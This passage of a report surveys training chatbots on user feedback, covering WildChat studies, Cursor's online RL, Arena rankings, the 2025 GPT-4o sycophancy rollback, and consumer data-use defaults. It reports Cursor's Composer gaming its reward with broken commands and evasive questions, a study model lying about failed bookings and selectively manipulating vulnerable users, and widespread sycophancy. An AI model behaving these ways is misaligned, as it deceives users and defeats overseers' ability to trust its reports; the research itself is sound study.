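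They began with about 20,000 WildChat conversations but could not use some 6,000 from silent users, who had left after one answer. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 exchanges. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these improved a little on all five tests, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The answers in the logs came from older OpenAI models, and the method might work better for a company that can use its own model's conversations.

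Liu and colleagues had less success. They had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the models in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without access to the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when trained on answers written with the WildChat complaints and 6.38 when trained on answers written without them. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, Vicuna started at 26.0 and scored 23.4 after training with the complaints and 28.0 after training without them. Mistral scored 31.8 with them and 51.7 without.

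A comparison of the new answers suggests why. When a reward model could see the complaint, it split almost evenly between answers written with the complaint and answers written without it. When it saw only the original request, it preferred the answer written without the complaint 81% of the time. People often complain about not getting things they never asked for. A model trained on such complaints may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a user has already said everything they want.

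In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user message into parts and sort the parts into three groups. A part is a fix if every acceptable answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as when it points out a factual error or a broken length limit. Fixes change the model's default behaviour. A part is an optional preference if it picks out only one kind of acceptable answer, such as an explanation with a kitchen analogy. Preferences train a second component that decides case by case whether to adjust an answer. Anything else, such as a sudden request for a poem, is not used for training. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were optional preferences and 38% were of no use.

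Putting fixes and preferences through the same training lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 69.7% to 67.6%. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction that Liu and colleagues' results suggest. Li and colleagues also had a model grade the feedback, which was fully usable in 50% of real tasks and 97% of tasks with simulated users. Simulated users explain themselves much better than people do, so experiments that rely on them may overstate how well the method works.

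Researchers disagree even about whether some messages show satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a good sign because the user is still engaged. On that basis, Peng and colleagues sorted 186,000 WildChat exchanges into four levels of satisfaction and trained a reward model on them without any preference pairs. The model beat all eight conventional reward models in the comparison, including two nearly nine times its size, on a test designed to detect a preference for style over substance, but it lost to seven of the eight on an older general test.

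A small number of complaints about refusals can distort a reward model. Users complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, a smaller version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%. Liu and colleagues saw the same bias in praise, which tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise models for not refusing, and some used praise to coax a model into harmful tasks. Including Meta's work on hearts, three teams have found that users' reactions push models away from refusing.

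Polite replies can also be mistaken for approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work in a simulated online shop by day and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the true outcome decided which attempts were accepted, the models' scores rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week. Kongsilp then used a second model as the judge, which relied on the customers' reactions. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night because it had counted between one and three polite farewells as successes. In one of these, the customer had warmly thanked the model for trying, although it had bought nothing. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best result for two weeks, but their performance then declined.

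In a separate customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had carried out their request, and 80% of the examples it learned from were failures they had thanked it for. The customers were simulated and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so these percentages may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The underlying problem still applies to them, because users' reactions can't reveal what the users themselves didn't know.

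### Code that people keep

Coding assistants have a better signal than most chatbots, because a programmer does something with the answer. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit as the programmer types, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 the company explained how it trains on the responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the score: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

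0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when there is more than a 25% chance that users will accept it. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours, so the feedback stays close to the current model's behavior.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions. Programmers may well value that, since a bad suggestion breaks their concentration, but making fewer suggestions isn't the same as writing better code.

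Acceptance also reflects only a quick look at the suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the Chinese company Tencent, that learns from the code left after the programmer has finished editing. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever is now between those two points as the correct completion, whether the model or the programmer wrote it. A language model trims this code to a sensible length and checks it, and the company then trains the completion model to produce it.

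Over 10,000 Tencent programmers use the tool daily, and each triggers an average of 273 requests. Training on 50,000 examples from this use, along with five months of work on the method, raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than one company's habits. Inside Tencent, the share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues also concede that the code a programmer ends up with may be a quick compromise.

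GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports how much accepted code programmers keep. With a new version of the Copilot assistant, the number of characters accepted and then kept rose 20%, and acceptance rose 12%. GitHub describes training another Copilot feature, which suggests edits, by reinforcement learning on scores from a grader it designed. A coding company with plenty of data on users' clicks therefore doesn't necessarily train on it directly.

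In March 2026 Cursor extended its approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases it again as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could itself have made users more satisfied.

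Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to game its rewards. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model issued a broken command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting broken commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the rate of edits was falling.

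Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish. That is plausible for code, but both tricks exploited how Cursor converted behaviour into scores, and the company caught the second by monitoring its own statistics. Meta's users gave 28% more hearts to the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

### Arena and its volunteers

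Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, openly asks visitors to judge models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. Anonymity keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and visitors choose their own questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the test questions in advance.

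Arena exists to collect votes on language models, but its voters aren't necessarily typical users. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with a million conversations from Arena's early years, when people came mainly to test the models. The Arena conversations were shorter and had more odd cases and badly defined tasks. The Arena requests that drew praise were of lower quality than a random sample, and many were attempts to get round a model's safety training. Most Arena conversations also end without a vote. Sacra, a research firm, put the totals at 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in its account of the site's growth to June 2026, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

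Developers get publicity from Arena's rankings and information from its votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web (2026). Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI also use Arena's evaluations to refine their models for users' preferences. A volunteer's vote can therefore help a developer choose between versions of a model before it is widely known.

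*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, argued that this arrangement favours the largest developers because they could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which a developer can use to tune a model to the preferences of Arena's voters.

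Selection alone can inflate a score, as it does when a reward model picks the best of many answers. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high through luck. New votes after the release would correct that error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of knowing which version Arena's voters liked best.

*LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* reports that Arena vehemently denied helping companies game its ranking. Arena replied that any developer may submit more models for testing, and that a company which submits fewer has not been treated unfairly. This is a fair answer to an accusation of favouritism in the rules, but it does little to answer the complaint about results. Few developers can afford to build 27 versions of a large model, and a ranking that rewards those who can is partly measuring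 their budgets.

The dispute did no visible harm to the business. Arena launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of evaluations, comparisons and votes they use. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million at that point to more than $100 million by October, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put its new valuation at $3.1 billion. Besides collecting preference votes, the company now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks.

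A smaller competitor sells its users' preferences more directly. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a free comparison site that had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees. AI developers pay it for private evaluations and preference data, and they and other business customers supply the vast majority of its revenue.

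## What happens when a model is trained to be liked

Meta's chatbots, trained on hearts, learned to gush and to say goodbye, which is irritating but mostly harmless. A model that wins approval by agreeing with people can do more damage, for example by telling someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

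### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

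Before launch, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. But none of the launch tests measured it. Given the good results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

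OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

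OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had found and how the model had behaved, but it was less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, a test that would have shown how much that change mattered. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a developer's launch tests can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused it.

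OpenAI's explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. The company did not publish how it weighted the signals, so these numbers are invented. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 1.5 lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs have 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.75. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. For a starting model that is equally likely to write either answer, with β at 0.1, perfect training would produce flattery less than 0.1% of the time in the first case and 92% of the time in the second. The two answers tie when thumbs have 40% of the weight. Several changes that each weaken the primary signal a little could pass separate tests and still together push the thumbs signal above 40%.

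OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, it had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose between several default personalities.

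### Why approval favours agreement

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to confront their boss can tell at once whether the reply is encouraging, but may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. By then, they are unlikely to go back and change their rating. OpenAI similarly wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Paid annotators don't have to live with the advice, but they can favour agreement too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used these labels to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though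 truthfulness helped as well. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. To get persuasive flattery, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 agreeable replies to each prompt. The reward model Anthropic had used for its Claude 2 chatbot scored this reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable at choosing the truthful reply as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had no stake in the misconceptions, so users who believe them might do worse.

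Yet this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, two kinds became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, and training with the reward model did not remove the sycophancy.

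Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used an AI grader that first assesses whether a user's claim needs correcting. Its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims.

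When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. Arena's voters judge replies to their own requests, so they more closely resemble people who rate ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs up or down. But the two groups also saw different examples under different instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

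A model can also become sycophantic without learning it from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. After learning to imitate demonstrations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

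AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and its rate of unwarranted agreement was about three points higher than when the rubrics played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

These results suggest that human preferences don't explain all sycophancy. But they don't rule out the reward based on users' thumbs ratings as a cause, because Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed sets of preference pairs rather than clicks from a live product.

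### Learning whom to manipulate

Users also differ from annotators in revealing a good deal about themselves in their conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model might do with this information. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

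In one setting, a simulated user talks to a therapy chatbot about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model had already been through safety training. But when every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour, it learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use and violence, and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

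Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, using background text which implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The text for the other users implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat everyone else properly. The results held when the clues in the text were less obvious.

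Targeting works because the model can give different answers in different conversations. It can win the approval of the exploitable 2% by encouraging them, without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. A developer looking at averages would notice very little, since even if every exploitable user got a harmful reply, that would be only one reply in fifty. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

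The remedies were disappointing. Williams and colleagues added conventional safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harm. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings in which manipulation was rewarded. They concede that the feedback was unrealistic in one of the four settings, where the chatbot advises people who are unsure whether to try something harmful. The 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users would reward manipulation. The experiment shows that such users can affect training even when they are few, and that a model can learn, without anyone intending it, to behave in a way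 that keeps the effect from showing up in average scores.

### How sycophantic deployed models are

Models agree too readily with ordinary users as well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

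The Decoder describes someone who left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues' main finding is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because their chart for general advice shows the models' difference from a human baseline of 39%. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was already more indulgent than people are before the notorious update.

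The study's tests ran from March to August 2025. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) give more recent figures for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They ran it with no special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be supportive, or to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy first | No instructions | Supportive | Agree |
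|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly pushes back | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Emotionally validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Sides with both parties to the same dispute | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

The first two rows come from different sets of questions, so they can be compared across but not down. The instructions had almost no effect on the model's knowledge but a large effect on whether it kept its answers under pressure. Without special instructions, it also sided with the user on 72% to 80% of two-option opinion questions, where a model that ignored the user's view would average 50%. The supportive and agreeable versions validated users equally often, but one was five times as likely as the other to end with a correct answer under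 pressure, a difference that a single sycophancy score would hide.

Giving a model information about the user also makes it more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points. Developers are adding memory and personalisation to their products because people find these features useful, but one drawback is more inappropriate agreement.

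### What agreement does to people

In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people with the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving version, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

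Cheng and colleagues did not include neutral replies as a comparison, because participants tended to read them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a three-week study of 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. By the end, those with a sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with others. The effect is small, but it appeared within three weeks and with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations.

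*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,510 people each made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet among people with opposite leanings, those who talked to the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive such people further apart.

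A second version, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and take this into account, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in even a slanted answer. Consistent with this, the chatbot narrowed the gap more among frequent AI users than among occasional ones.

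These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two teams made different comparisons. A sycophantic chatbot may be better than no advice for someone dividing their savings, but still be worse than a frank chatbot for someone who has quarrelled with a friend. Flattery about one's own conduct is harder to discount than a one-sided case for buying shares, and it can seldom be checked against a correct number.

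### Whether flattery pays

People who enjoy a chatbot come back, which brings in revenue and more feedback to train on. People who dislike flattery may leave, in which case more of the feedback comes from people who like it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to curb sycophancy and that regulators should require audits before release.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was the easiest to talk to. OpenAI's promise of a choice of personalities therefore looks less like a remedy, since many users might choose a sycophantic one.

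Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 lower than the standard model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Its instructions had changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the tone. In a separate test with 198 people, the version they used had no detectable effect on the quality of the emails they wrote.

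Developers reply that flattery makes users trust them less. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's personality deeply affects how far people trust it, and the company withdrew an update that had done well in A/B tests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found some users complaining that its feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position. Some had lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others valued the same behaviour as support.

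The experiments also suggest that, beyond a certain point, more flattery doesn't make people like a chatbot more. Naveed and Fain's participants rated neither of the more sycophantic versions higher than the standard model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again, though that last difference could be chance. Commercial pressure may therefore discourage developers from making chatbots either much blunter or much more flattering than they are now. But these studies measured ratings and short-term choices, and a company deciding how to train its model would care more about whether users still subscribe a year later.

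Evidence that the fixes worked is mostly indirect. The rollback removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI announced its new launch checks before it could have had results from them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's fixes reduced sycophancy. A direct test would ask the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and its successors the same questions. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that predates the update, and Naveed and Fain tested a later model using mostly different measures.

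Naveed and Fain's results show that sycophancy persisted after the 2025 repairs, but that one form of it is easy to reduce. Written instructions alone made GPT-5.4-mini far more accurate under pressure. However, people gave this version the lowest ratings, which is a problem for a developer that relies on user approval.

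## What users agree to

The people whose chats make up WildChat knowingly traded them for free access. Most chatbot users never make a decision like that. A setting determines whether the developer may train on their chats, and in most of the large consumer products this setting is on until the user turns it off, which is called an opt-out default. Under an opt-in default, the developer may train only on the chats of people who have turned the setting on.

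### Six products compared

The table gives the terms for individual users in late 2026. Most entries come from the companies' own pages, chiefly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the help pages for Microsoft's Copilot. Meta's entries are older and come mainly from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a Stanford study of six US developers' privacy policies as of May 2025. Google's default also comes from that study. For xAI's chatbot, Grok, the retention terms come from xAI and its sister company X, and the off switch comes from a guide by DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services. AARP, the US organisation for older people, quotes X's notice that it might train on people's exchanges with Grok.

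| | Training on chats | How to refuse | Retention | Human review | Chats the user rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro) | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff and contractors, to improve models unless the user has refused; also for abuse, support and legal matters | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even after a refusal |
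| Anthropic (Claude Free, Pro, Max) | User must choose; the 2025 pop-up had the switch already on | Privacy settings, or an incognito chat | Up to 5 years with training on; otherwise 30 days | Safety review of flagged chats | Entire conversation stored for up to 5 years; Anthropic may train on it |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years for reviewed chats | A subset of chats | Can include the last 24 hours of chats, for up to 3 years, even after a refusal |
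| Meta (Meta AI, May 2025) | On by default | No clear route; an objection form in the EU | As long as Meta needs the data | Contractors have read transcripts | Policy silent |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On by default for signed-in adults in most countries | Separate switches for text and voice | 18 months by default | Some chats, with no way to refuse | Policy silent in May 2025 |
| xAI (Grok) | Possible | Turn off "Improve the Model" | Private and deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

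The last column matters most for human feedback. A user who clicks the thumbs-down button also hands over the text being rated. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on the whole conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Google's terms go further. If a user who has turned training off submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with any files in them. Someone who reports a bad recipe may therefore also send Google a question they asked about a blood test earlier that day.

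Some of this has a technical reason. The training methods described earlier cannot learn from a thumbs-down without the prompt and the reply, and Meta's heart model also used up to ten turns of history. This is a good reason to collect the conversation that the user rated, but a much weaker reason to collect a different conversation from the same morning.

Turning the setting off also doesn't stop every use of a user's data. Microsoft stops training its generative models on the user's future chats, but can still use them for general product improvements and advertising. Anthropic may train its safety systems on chats it has flagged for review. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the programming environments in its coding tool, Codex. It also has a programme that gives approved people access for sensitive security work, and it may train on those sessions regardless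 of the main setting.

Paid reviewers read some users' chats. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. This turns a user's chat into a demonstration, as the first section uses the term. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. OpenAI also sends selected content to service providers for annotation, under confidentiality terms, and advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

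### Why business customers start outside

When a company buys a chatbot for its staff, the provider usually doesn't train on their content by default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from software that uses its API (its interface for programmers), unless the customer opts in. Anthropic and Microsoft also exclude their commercial customers' content from training.

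Part of the reason is legal. A hospital or law firm that puts other people's records into a chatbot has duties to those people. European law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company acts in some cases as a processor for its commercial users. A processor that trained its own products on a client's records would be pursuing its own purpose. Microsoft's more practical explanation is that commercial customers have compliance requirements that vary by industry and country, and need to manage the data they own separately.

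Bargaining power probably matters too. A bank has its lawyers read the contract before it signs, and it can take a large order elsewhere. King and colleagues call the result a two-tier system, in which paying customers have privacy by default and the public has to ask for it. But training is also on by default for people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic's policy, unlike those of other large developers, allowed training on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, replaced that rule for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used the company's programming tool, Claude Code.

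New users would state their preference when signing up, and existing users in a pop-up window. The new terms were first due to take effect on 28 September, but Anthropic moved the date to 8 October, according to its log of policy changes. After the deadline, people had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. The new terms applied to new chats and any old chats that users resumed.

The pop-up drew the most criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small switch for training, already turned on. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

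In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) interpreted this change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler was writing for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* also said that users could choose whether to include their chats, and treated the change as bringing Claude into line with ChatGPT and Gemini.

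The two descriptions fit different users. Anthropic did not enrol people who ignored the pop-up, since after 8 October they could not use Claude until they had chosen. But it did enrol anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch, while under the old terms a careless click on a policy update did not enrol anyone. Wheeler's reading is closer to what happened to the people a default affects, who are those not paying attention.

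The new terms also extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training, though the two periods measure slightly different things. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company takes 30 days to erase a chat from its systems after the user deletes it. It may keep a de-identified copy of a chat for training for up to five years.

Anthropic can also keep submitted feedback for the longer period of up to five years, whether or not the user allows training on their chats. If someone who has refused training presses thumbs-down on one answer, the company can store the entire conversation and may train on it. It first removes the link to the person's user ID, and it does not combine the feedback with their other chats. It also leaves out raw material from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

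### Whether this amounts to consent

People consent, in the ordinary sense, when they know what they are agreeing to and could reasonably have refused. Chatbot users often don't know what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues needed 28 documents to work out what six developers did with chats, and OpenAI's terms alone were spread over at least six. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out practices that were disclosed only in a subsidiary policy or a help page. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the subsidiary ones.

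Even users who read every page of the terms would learn little about what happens to their data. King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know which data the companies remove before training or how they clean the rest. Anthropic's pop-up was an improvement by this standard because it asked every existing user to choose, though it also suggested which answer to give.

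The wording of a setting can also push users toward one choice. OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", is accurate but incomplete, and it presents turning the setting off as declining to help everyone. King and colleagues regard this as an attempt to make users feel guilty. A label such as "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would describe the same setting without appealing to their wish to help others.

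There is less evidence on whether people have a real choice. King and colleagues expect that most users won't opt out unless a clear prompt or an easy way to do so encourages them. They cite general research showing that people seldom change defaults, but give no figure for how many chatbot users have turned training off. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, since a user who leaves training on may approve of it, not care, or not know about it.

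Comparing the share of users who allow training under each default would be more revealing. If people had firm views about training, roughly the same share would allow it under either default. A large gap would mean that many of them were accepting whichever setting the company chose. Anthropic has used both defaults and could make that comparison, although the pop-up changed more than the default.

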